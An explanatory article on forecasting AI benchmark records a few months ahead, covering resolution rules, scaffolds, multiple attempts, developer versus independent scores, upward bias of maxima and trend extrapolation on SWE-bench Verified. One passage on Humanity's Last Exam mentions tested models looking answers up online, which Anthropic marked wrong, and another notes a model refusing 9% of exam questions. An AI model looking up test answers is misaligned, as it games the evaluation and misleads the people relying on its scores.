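# Forecasting AI benchmark records a few months ahead

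## What exactly is being forecast?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. Its record is the highest published score so far. Forecasters often try to predict the record a few months ahead. At the end of August, for example, they might forecast what the best score on a coding test will be on 31 December. The answer depends partly on how fast models improve, but also on when companies release them, when the scores appear, and which scores the forecasting question's rules accept. Over a few months, these practical matters can decide the result.

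*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark in the usual sense, as test data plus a metric, adopted by a research community as a common way to compare methods. The model with the best score holds the record or, in the older term, is the "state of the art". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) found that benchmarks are central to how companies launch and market their models. It also pointed out that the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks, for instance in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

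### How a percentage arises

SWE-bench Verified is a good first case because so many forecasters have tried to forecast it. It consists of 500 real software problems from GitHub, the site where programmers store code and report bugs. In one, a user of the mathematics library SymPy reports that a function crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), because the code uses a variable before giving it a value. The model receives the report and the unfixed code, and has to write the fix.

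Grading is automatic. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each task comes with two groups of tests, which the model never sees. One group failed before the human programmers' fix and passed after it, so it shows whether the model has fixed the fault. The other passed both before and after, so it shows whether the model has broken something else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes. The score is the number of solved tasks divided by 500, so each task is worth 0.2 percentage points. When the benchmark came out in August 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 166 tasks, or 33.2%.

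Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, estimate that about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. A score depends on both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, prompts and a loop in which to act. Brand and Denain noted that GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 23% with a different scaffold.

Companies publish scores for their own models in launch posts and in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists results on SWE-Bench Pro, a separate coding benchmark, with OpenAI's figures taken from release posts and Google DeepMind's from a model card. A benchmark's authors may also keep a leaderboard. SWE-bench has one that accepts any coding system, and another view in which every model runs in the same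 bare scaffold. Independent evaluators are another source. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs some benchmarks itself and collects results on others. Scores from these sources often differ for the same model, which is one reason a forecaster has to know which source will settle the question.

### Questions, medians and intervals

A forecasting question needs a resolution rule, the text that fixes which source, settings and cut-off time decide the answer. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that drew 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question was "What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st 2025?" This wording doesn't specify how many attempts a model may make at each task. The organisers accepted only single-attempt scores, where the model submits one answer per task. They rejected a reported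 71.7% for OpenAI's o3 because, by their account, it took the best of five attempts, and a working engineer has no hidden tests to identify the best one.

A benchmark record can be the subject of a yes/no question, such as Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved No. It can also be the subject of a question about timing, such as Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024), which resolved to 30 June 2025. A forecaster who had the full probability distribution of the record at every date could answer all of these questions.

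Forecasters usually summarise the distribution with a few numbers. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to land above or below. An 80% interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the result, normally with a 10% chance of the result falling on each side. Even when a forecaster's 80% intervals are good, about one result in five should fall outside them.

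Intervals that cover different probabilities are easy to confuse. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* showed a median of 79.8% from only five forecasters, with a 50% interval (the middle half of the distribution) of 74.5% to 85.4%. If the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the 80% interval is nearly twice as wide, from about 69% to 90%.

Betting markets give probabilities for ranges. On Manifold, where people mostly bet play money, traders in *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* at one point put 59% on a result between 75% and 85%, 31% on 85% to 90%, 5% on anything higher and just under 5% on anything lower. Spreading each probability evenly over its range gives a median near 83% and an 80% interval of about 76% to 89%. Chatfield (1998) warned in *Prediction Intervals* that such intervals tend to be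 too narrow, since forecasts usually do worse on new data than on the data used to make them.

Different kinds of people ask these questions. The survey came from AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, with researchers from the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios and forecasts. The group repeated it for 2026, and in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Futures Project staff said they found it useful to record their own predictions first. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open collect forecasts from the public. AI policy analysts also register forecasts, partly to measure their errors afterwards. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) looked at the best model rather than the average one because the best model determines what people can automate at a given time and is most likely to bring new risks.

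### The record as a running maximum

Let t₀ be the day of the forecast and T the day on which the question closes. The record at T is

R(T) = max( R(t₀), B ),

where R(t₀) is the record today and B is the best accepted score that anyone publishes after t₀ and up to T. If nobody publishes an accepted score in that time, R(T) is simply today's record. Suppose the record is 80% and the next three accepted scores are 74%, 79% and 83%. The record stays at 80% through the first two and then moves to 83%. It cannot fall, because a weak new result does not erase an old strong one.

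This makes the record rise in steps. One example is ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning benchmark run by the organisation ARC Prize. In its results table, the highest score listed from June 2026 onward was 92.5% on 9 July, 95.0% on 2 September and 95.8% on 17 November. The record stayed flat for 55 days and then for 76, although the table has 33 other entries from between 9 July and 17 November.

Steps can also be very large. On ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark, the best listed score was 30.16% from 24 July until 2 September, when GPT-6 scored 99.95%. By the dates in that table, questions closing on 1 and 2 September would have had answers almost 70 points apart.

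A benchmark record can stay flat for months, as if progress had stopped, and then rise again. The SWE-bench Verified record went from 54.2% to 62.2% in December 2024, gained a couple of points in January, and then stayed flat for over two months. One trader in the Manifold market complained that it had improved by only 2.4 points in three months. By 8 May 2025, according to Binksmith and colleagues, it was at 70%.

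The claim that a record never falls holds only while the rules and the accepted scores stay the same. An organiser may disqualify a score after finding that the model had seen the answers in training. An evaluator may also change its test setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that an upgrade in February 2026 raised scores significantly, after which old and new results were no longer comparable. Some questions concern a ranking on a given day rather than a running maximum. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) depends on what a leaderboard shows at about 5 p.m. Eastern time on that day, so a model that led last month will not count if the leaderboard's owners have removed it by then.

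Even R(t₀), apparently the one known quantity in the formula, can be wrong. The survey's organisers told respondents that the record on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, was 35%. They had missed a score of 45% that the US AI Safety Institute had already obtained with OpenAI's o1. On SWE-bench Verified, Binksmith and colleagues excluded o3's 71.7% under their rules, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a later analysis of the same survey, gives 71.7% as the score after o3's announcement. A respondent who used that number as a baseline started about ten points above the record that the organisers recognised.

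### Announcement, release, evaluation, publication

Every new score has four dates: when the company announces the model, when it releases the model to users, when someone evaluates the model on the benchmark, and when the score is published. For a big launch, all four may seem to fall on the same day because the developer runs the tests beforehand and publishes the results in the launch post. They can also be months apart, as when OpenAI announced o3 with benchmark scores in December 2024 and released it in April 2025.

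Suppose the record on a benchmark is 80% and the question closes on 31 December. A company announces a new model on 10 December without giving a score and opens it to users on 22 December. An independent evaluator finds that it scores 84% and publishes the result on 9 January. The answer is 84% if the rule covers all models released by 31 December and leaves time for results to come in, but 80% if it covers only scores published by then. If the company had included the 84% in its announcement, the answer would be 84% under the publication rule too, provided that the rule accepts developer-reported scores.

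Real questions use both kinds of rule. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* covers models released by 31 August 2026 and allows two more months for results. (METR is an independent evaluator, and a model's time horizon is roughly how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.) The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for OpenAI's highest scoring model be* (2025) used the value displayed on 31 December 2025 and excluded anything marked as an estimate. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* mixes the two rules. The index combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The question uses the scores Epoch AI has reported by 31 December, but the person who resolves it may include a model released in 2026 and tested later, so a forecast about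 a model released in December depends partly on what that person would decide.

Academic work tends to date a score by the model's release. Pimpale and colleagues put a model on the frontier if no model released earlier has a higher score. This makes sense for studying how capability grows, but it means that a late test result can change the record for past dates. For example, o1's 45% on Cybench counts from o1's release date, whether or not forecasters knew of it then. A question that goes by publication date avoids this, because a score counts only from the day it is published.

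### Four unknowns

The pieces now fit into one expression. For each model i whose score is not yet public, write sᵢ for the score, aᵢ for the release date and ℓᵢ for the publication lag, the time between release and the appearance of the score in the source that decides the question. Let cᵢ be 1 if the rules accept the score and 0 if they don't. Under a rule that goes by publication,

R(T) = max( R(t₀), the largest sᵢ with t₀ < aᵢ + ℓᵢ ≤ T and cᵢ = 1 ).

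A forecaster has to estimate how good the next models will be (s), when they will arrive (a), how long their scores will take to appear (ℓ), and which scores will count (c). These models include some that have already been released but that nobody has tested yet. The lag is negative when scores appear before the model is released, as they did by about four months for the o3 scores that OpenAI gave out in December 2024. Some scores never appear. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, the survey's final figure for 2025 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have done better, but nobody had evaluated them, so they had no effect on the answer.

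How much each unknown matters depends on the horizon. A one-month release delay takes up a quarter of a four-month horizon, but only about a fiftieth of a four-year one. Over four months, only a handful of models may have a real chance at the record, and some of them are probably finished and in testing inside the companies. The outcome can depend entirely on whether one of them comes out on 20 December or 10 January. Over several years, such delays mostly stop mattering, and the forecaster has to focus on the underlying rate of progress and whether the benchmark will still be in use. OpenAI, for example, helped create SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 but has already stopped using it, as it explains in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*.

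## Which scores count, and why do two evaluators report different numbers?

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports two scores for the same model on the same benchmark, 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. Either would have been a record, since the previous best was about 30%. The 99.9% score raised the record by almost 70 points, while the 62.7% score would have raised it by about 32.

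The two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses, differ in what the model can remember. With "Standard", the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. "Provider Adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize considers both results valid. Standard compares models under the same minimal conditions, while Provider Adapter tests how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it.

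### How much each choice can move a score

Epoch AI examined the steps of running a benchmark in its Gradient Updates newsletter and found that the scaffold mattered more than any other part of the test setup. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A shared scaffold makes models easier to compare, but it may understate what a model can do in a polished product such as Claude Code. A scaffold made for one model can overstate the model's ability if its makers tuned it to the benchmark.

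Some benchmarks have separate scores with and without tools. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and its test summary, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with tools that included web search and code execution. Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, according to a table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the company's system cards. In June 2026, the record without tools therefore rose by 2.2 points, while the record with tools stayed at 64.7%. By September the record with tools was at least 65.0%, the score that OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports for Claude Fable 5.1. The post lists OpenAI's own new model at 57.2%.

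You can't convert one of these series into the other by adding a constant. In R&D World's table, tools added 5.5 points for Mythos 5 but 10.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Web search also makes it harder to define cheating, because people discuss the exam's questions online. Anthropic blocked known sources, had another Claude model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the tested model had looked it up. An evaluator with a different list of blocked sites could get a different score.

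Giving a model several attempts at each task can raise its score as much as a new scaffold does, depending on how the final answer is chosen. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) quotes OpenAI's results for o1 on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students. The model averaged 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. Other scores don't depend on choosing a final answer, because they count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, OpenAI's launch post gives Astra 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The older GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 55.9% to 68.7% on the same comparison.

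If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved 1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴, or about 96%, of the tasks within four attempts. Its actual gain was smaller, so there must be many tasks that it almost never solves. A forecaster therefore can't work out a four-attempt score from a single-attempt score without knowing how the failures are spread over the tasks.

Developers also choose how much reasoning effort a model uses before it answers. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. Effort made much less difference with the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort levels.

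*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested how scores change when models get larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments they read and write. The researchers, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per run on their five main benchmarks, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. They also let the models resubmit answers. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, kept rising well past the usual limits. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. If an evaluator keeps the same modest budget for years while developers raise theirs with each release, the evaluator's record will probably rise more slowly than the developers' records.

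Evaluators sometimes leave tasks out, but this probably has little effect on scores. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI uses 484 because, according to its SWE-bench page, the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines, in some cases because they need network access. Leaving out those 16 would change GPT-5 Mini's score on one leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible effect is 16/500, or 3.2 points, but the real effect is likely far smaller because 11 of the 16 tasks have been solved by at least one model.

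With 477 tasks, the possible error is larger. A model that solves 358 of them scores 75.1%. On all 500 tasks, it would score 71.6% if it failed every missing one and 76.2% if it solved them all. Its score on all 500 would probably be close to 75%, but the 23 missing tasks could change the answer to a question about whether the record has reached 75%.

An outside evaluator also needs access to the model, normally through an API, an interface that lets programs send it requests. Epoch AI's newsletter post cites OpenAI's finding that its newer API improved SWE-bench Verified results by up to 3%. MiniMax reported a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, where an agent deals with a simulated user. Many companies host open-weight models, and Epoch AI found that some hosts returned empty or truncated answers. One host failed to receive the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight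 model, so all three levels performed the same. Hosts had more trouble with a newer model, GLM-4.6, than with an established one. Early independent scores for a new open-weight model may therefore be too low.

Prompts have a smaller effect, at least on simple benchmarks. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures (which control how random the output is) on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI saw that much variation even with an unchanged setup. The standard error of a score p on n questions is about √(p(1 − p)/n), or 3 percentage points here.

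That formula treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool. A record is measured on a fixed set of tasks, so the relevant noise is how much the score changes when someone runs the same tasks again. Suppose a model always solves 350 of the 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, never solves 50, and has an even chance on each of the other 100. It scores 80% on average. The standard deviation of the number solved is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, or 1 percentage point, whereas the formula gives 1.8 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard deviation from 1 point to about 0.3.

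### Do developers report higher scores than independent evaluators?

With so many choices available, developers could report much better results than outsiders can reproduce. Epoch AI checked for this on GPQA Diamond with eight models, each from a different developer. It subtracted its own score from the developer's and divided the difference by the standard error of its own score. A resulting z-value beyond about ±1.96 would have counted as a significant difference.

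| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 0.15 |
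| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | −1.00 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. This is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark, but not against small ones. The standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points, so the test could detect only gaps of roughly 4 to 6 points or more. If every developer had added 2 points to its score, the test would probably have missed it, and 2 points can easily decide a question about a record.

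The first score is higher for six of the eight models, and the average difference across all eight is 0.7 points. Adding the z-values and dividing by √8 gives a combined z-value of about 0.7, still far from significant. Mistral hadn't published a score for Mistral Large, so that figure came from a third party that the company endorsed. Without that model, the average difference is 1.1 points, which isn't significant either.

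Epoch AI acknowledged that its comparison covers one benchmark and one model per developer, and that it treats its own evaluation as correct. GPQA Diamond is also unusually easy to run, since the model only has to pick one of four answers, yet evaluators have still reported different scores on it. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that Anthropic scored the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 65%, while Epoch AI's own 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to differences in settings, but couldn't identify them because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

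### o3 on FrontierMath

Results on FrontierMath have differed much more. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems, when no other model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Crouse reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that the smaller o4-mini did best in that round of tests, with 15% to 19%.

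Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on different problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, said that every released version of o3 used less computing power than that one. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, but the headline number came from what its research chief called "aggressive test-time compute settings".

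The published numbers don't show how much each of these contributed. A similar gap for o3-mini suggests the change of model wasn't the whole explanation. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's figure of over 32% for o3-mini with a Python tool, against 11% in Epoch AI's scaffold. OpenAI had also paid for the development of FrontierMath, which is a reason to look closely at its claims, as Fortune (2025) urged. The funding doesn't explain why OpenAI's models scored lower in Epoch AI's tests, but the differences in setup might.

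A forecaster in January 2025 could take the record to be either 2% or about 25%. Epoch AI's analysis of the AI Digest survey lists 2% as the starting score and 24% as the score after o3. The question resolved at 40.7%, so an accurate forecast meant predicting a rise of about 39 points in a year from the lower starting score, compared with about 17 from 24%.

### Why a maximum is biased upward

Suppose that all evaluators are honest, use the same settings and get the right score on average. The record will still tend to overstate how good the best model is. Let X₁, …, Xₘ be the published scores, and let E[Xᵢ] be the average that would result from repeating test i many times. The maximum can't be lower than any single score, so

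E[max(X₁, …, Xₘ)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₘ]).

The two sides are equal only if a model with the highest average comes out on top, or ties for the top, every time.

If five models are equally good, each with a true average of 80%, and a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, one set of results might be 79.1%, 80.6%, 81.8%, 78.4% and 80.2%. Their average is 80.0%, but the record is 81.8%. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the expected maximum of five scores is 1.16 standard deviations above the true average. The expected record is therefore 80 + 1.16 × 1.5 = 81.7%, close to the record in this example. Each model has a 9% chance of scoring 82% or more, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 38%.

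More testing increases the bias if every result counts. If three evaluators each test all five models, there are 15 scores, and the expected record is 82.6%. It falls to about 80.6% if a single evaluator publishes only the average of ten runs per model. The bias also shrinks when one model is clearly better than the rest, because lucky results for the others no longer matter.

A forecast of the record needs no correction for this bias, because the inflated number decides the question. But because the record is inflated, a model that is better than the record holder may still fail to beat it. In the example, a sixth model with a true average of 81% is better than all the others but has only about a one-in-three chance of beating a record of 81.7% in a single run.

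A company can also raise its published score by trying several settings and reporting only the best result. OpenAI's launch post for Astra reports "the maximum at any effort". ARC Prize's six Provider Adapter results average 98.3%, while the best is 99.9%. Part of this difference may be a real effect of effort, but the best score came at "high" effort, two levels below the maximum.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that an advance draft of the post gave 98.6%, ARC Prize's figure for maximum effort. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that companies can rerun tests under different conditions very quickly, and that doing so helps their marketing.

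### How parallel attempts changed the SWE-bench Verified record

Anthropic's 2025 launch posts gave two kinds of score for SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing Claude 4* reports 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 with a single attempt and 80.2% with "high compute". The larger Opus 4 scored 72.5% and 79.4%. To get the higher scores, Anthropic had the model make several attempts at each task in parallel, discarded any fix that broke tests the model was allowed to see, and used an internal scoring model to pick the best of the rest.

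Anthropic used the same method for Sonnet 4.5, which scored 77.2% on average over ten single-attempt runs and 82.0% with selection. Claude 4 came out on 22 May 2025, the date of MacRumors' *Claude 4 Debuts with Two New Models Focused on Coding and Reasoning* (2025), and Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. The record depends on which kind of score counts:

| Date in 2025 | Record, single attempt | Record, selection allowed |
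|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| 29 September | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| 31 December | 80.9% | at least 82.0% |

The two records may have been only about a point apart by the end of the year. But the record with selection allowed passed 80% on 22 May, while the single-attempt record was still below 80% more than four months later. Progress also looks faster with single attempts, because that record rose by 4.5 points between the two launches and the record with selection allowed rose by only 1.8.

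There is a reasonable case for accepting the higher scores, because Anthropic didn't use the hidden tests to choose between attempts and a programmer could in principle do the same thing at work. This distinguishes them from the best-of-five score for o3 that the AI Digest survey's organisers rejected. But Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* objected that users had no access to the version that produced the higher scores. They might count for a question about what companies can achieve with a lot of computing, but shouldn't for one about what a customer gets from one request.

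News reports don't reliably make the distinction. Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5, claims it's the world's best coding model* gave the score as 82%, while Techzine gave 77.2%. A forecaster who collects past records from the news could easily mix the two series and see a false jump or standstill.

### Press releases, leaderboards and named evaluators

Some questions resolve based on the scores companies announce. Manifold's *Best Lab on SWE-Bench Verified EOY 2025* was to resolve to the lab with the highest score in an official press release from one of the listed labs, and it didn't specify the number of attempts or the scaffold. Such a rule captures new scores quickly, but it lets each company choose its best settings and can count a version of a model that the public never gets, as with o3 on FrontierMath.

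Press releases can also change. Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra post and found that OpenAI had changed several scores within hours, including some for competitors. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the post listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on the afternoon of 3 September, 78% about three hours later and 83% the next day, and it has since returned to 87.8%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of "a few percentage points" and that it made the changes to give the best estimates. Anyone writing a forecasting question that relies on a press release should therefore specify which version counts.

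An official leaderboard usually has more consistent rules, but it may list more than one top score. ARC Prize now lists both Standard and Provider Adapter results, so 99.9% is a valid answer to a question that asks only for "the top score on ARC-AGI-3", even if the question's author had the Standard setup in mind. Organisers can also contradict themselves. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet gave Astra's Standard score as 66% in a post, when the published table had 62.7%. Leaderboards can also omit new models. R&D World noted that Sonnet 4.5 hadn't yet appeared on important third-party leaderboards on 30 September, the day after its launch.

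Naming one evaluator removes most of the freedom to pick favourable settings and makes old and new scores easier to compare. However, the evaluator's own limits then affect the result. Epoch AI reports its own results only for models it can run itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a limit of 1 million tokens per problem, with a forced answer once the model has used 660,000. A model that needs more tokens will score lower there than in its developer's tests.

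Safety filters can have a similar effect. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, which shares its weights with Mythos 5, refused 9% of the questions when the evaluator Artificial Analysis tested it on Humanity's Last Exam. Fable 5 scored 53%, still a record among Artificial Analysis's results, while Anthropic reported 59.0% for Mythos 5 without tools. Artificial Analysis (2026) used a feature that passes blocked questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so some of the answers in its tests weren't Fable 5's own.

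Even "Epoch AI's score" can be ambiguous. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a mathematics system that solved 23 of 48 problems on FrontierMath's hardest tier, or 48%, a new high at the time. Epoch AI ran the test and kept the problems from the developers, but it entered them through the system's own interface instead of its standard scaffold with the token limit. The score would therefore count under a rule that accepts any result obtained by Epoch AI, but not under one that requires its standard setup.

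When a question names an evaluator but only the developer's score is out, the best guide to the evaluator's score is the gap between the two sources for earlier models on the same benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a developer's score of 90% would suggest an Epoch AI score of about 89%, give or take a few points. On FrontierMath, the gaps were at least 15 points for o3 and at least 21 for o3-mini. They are not stable enough for a similar correction, so a forecast needs a much wider interval until the named evaluator publishes its result.

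## How is a recent trend projected forward?

The simplest way to forecast a record is to assume that it will keep rising at its recent pace. The forecaster needs a list of past records and must choose a scale for the trend line and how far back to look. On SWE-bench Verified, how far back to look matters most.

### The record up to 31 August 2025

Suppose it is 31 August 2025 and the question asks for the best single-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified by 31 December. The starting point is the 74.5% that Claude Opus 4.1 scored in August, which AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives as the best score of mid-2025. The record got there in steps:

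| Date | Record | Model or system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.2% | GPT-4o | OpenAI |
| Before December 2024 | 54.2% | An outside team's system | SWE-bench leaderboard |
| December 2024 | 62.2% | An outside team's system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pimpale and colleagues |
| January 2025 | 64.6% | An outside team's system | SWE-bench leaderboard |
| By 8 May 2025 | 70% | Not named | Binksmith and colleagues |
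| 22 May 2025 | 72.7% | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic |
| 5 August 2025 | 74.5% | Claude Opus 4.1 | AI Futures Project |

Some of these entries are open to dispute. The winter records belong to teams that built elaborate scaffolds around existing models. Pimpale and colleagues got only about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a plain scaffold, while the best public system using the same model scored 62.2%. Such systems submit one answer per task but often retry before submitting it, so a strict single-attempt rule might reject them.

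The first row is OpenAI's figure for one model, and other teams may have had better systems by the end of that month. The table leaves out GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days after Opus 4.1, because OpenAI tested it on only 477 of the 500 tasks.

### Two straight lines

Let h be the time from today to the closing date and w the length of the window, the stretch of past data that sets the pace. A straight line in percentage points gives

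forecast = R(t₀) + (h/w) × (R(t₀) − R(t₀ − w)).

The forecast is for four months ahead, and the trend is measured over the previous six months. In that time the record rose from 64.6% at the end of February to 74.5%, a gain of 9.9 points. Continuing at the same rate for four months adds two-thirds of that gain, or 6.6 points, which gives a forecast of 81.1%.

A line in points has an obvious defect, which is that it eventually passes 100%. Forecasters therefore often draw the line in log-odds instead. The log-odds of a score p is

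L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

which is 0 at 50%, 1 at about 73%, 2 at about 88% and 3 at about 95%. Each further step of 1 is worth fewer points as the score nears the top. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped curve when the forecaster turns it back into percentages with p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

For the same six-month window, the log-odds rose from 0.6015 to 1.0721, a gain of 0.4706. Adding two-thirds of that gives 1.3858, or 80.0%. The other windows work the same way:

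| Window | Record at its start | Gain in points | Forecast, line in points | Gain in log-odds | Forecast, line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 72.7% | 1.8 | 76.9% | 0.093 | 76.8% |
| 6 months | 64.6% | 9.9 | 81.1% | 0.471 | 80.0% |
| 12 months | 33.2% | 41.3 | 88.3% | 1.771 | 84.1% |

The forecasts range from 76.8% to 88.3%, and most of that 11.5-point spread comes from the choice of window. Changing the scale moves the forecast by 0.1 points with the three-month window, about 1 point with the six-month window, and 4 points with the twelve-month window.

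The windows give different forecasts because progress had slowed. The record gained 29 points between August and December 2024 but only 12.3 in the next eight months. The gain in log-odds also fell, from about 0.30 a month to 0.07, so the slowdown isn't just an effect of scores nearing the maximum. A twelve-month line averages the two periods, so it projects a faster pace than the record had kept since December.

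The three-month forecast has a different weakness, which is that its window is so short that the result depends a lot on whether it starts before or after the last big jump. The window starts on 31 May, nine days after Claude Sonnet 4 set a record, so it misses that jump. If it had started on 8 May, when the record was 70%, the line in points would have reached 79.3% rather than 76.9%.

The disputed entries matter less, except for the first row. Counting GPT-5 at 75% would raise each of the three straight-line forecasts by about 1 point. Rejecting the January system and starting the six-month window from 62.2% would raise that window's forecasts to 82.7% in points and 81.1% in log-odds. The first row would change if some team's system had already reached 45% by the end of August 2024, and the twelve-month forecasts would then drop from 88.3% to 84.3% in points and from 84.1% to 81.7% in log-odds.

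The record on 31 December was 80.9%, so the six-month window gave the closest forecast on both scales. One outcome is too little evidence to adopt six months as a rule.

### Going through a general capability measure

All six forecasts use a single benchmark's history, here only seven records. Results on other benchmarks also help show how fast models are improving. Pimpale and colleagues tested whether a forecaster does better by first predicting the general capability of the best models, then estimating how such a model would score on the benchmark.

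Their direct method fits an S-curve to the frontier models' scores,

y = σ(ax + b),

where x is the release date, y is the score as a fraction, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). This is the log-odds line again, except that it runs as close as possible to all the frontier points instead of joining two of them. The two-step method puts a capability measure z in between:

z = cx + d,
y = σ(ez + f).

The researchers fit the first equation only to frontier models and the second to all the models in their data, because they assume that general capability relates to a benchmark score in the same way for strong and weak models.

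Pimpale and colleagues tried two measures for z. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The rating depends on how often a model wins and against which models. The other is the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. In earlier work that they cite, it accounted for around 80% of that variation.

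Substituting the first equation into the second gives

y = σ(ec·x + ed + f).

Both methods forecast a straight line in log-odds over time, but they estimate its slope from different data. The direct method uses a handful of frontier scores on one benchmark, while the two-step method estimates c from frontier models' general capability and e from all the models tested on the benchmark.

To see which version predicts best, the researchers ran a backtest, making forecasts from old data and checking them against later results. They used 38 models with scores on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, including GPQA and a set of hard mathematics problems. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth,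 a procedure called an expanding window. When they tested the principal component, they left the target benchmark out of it so that the scores being predicted couldn't influence the forecast.

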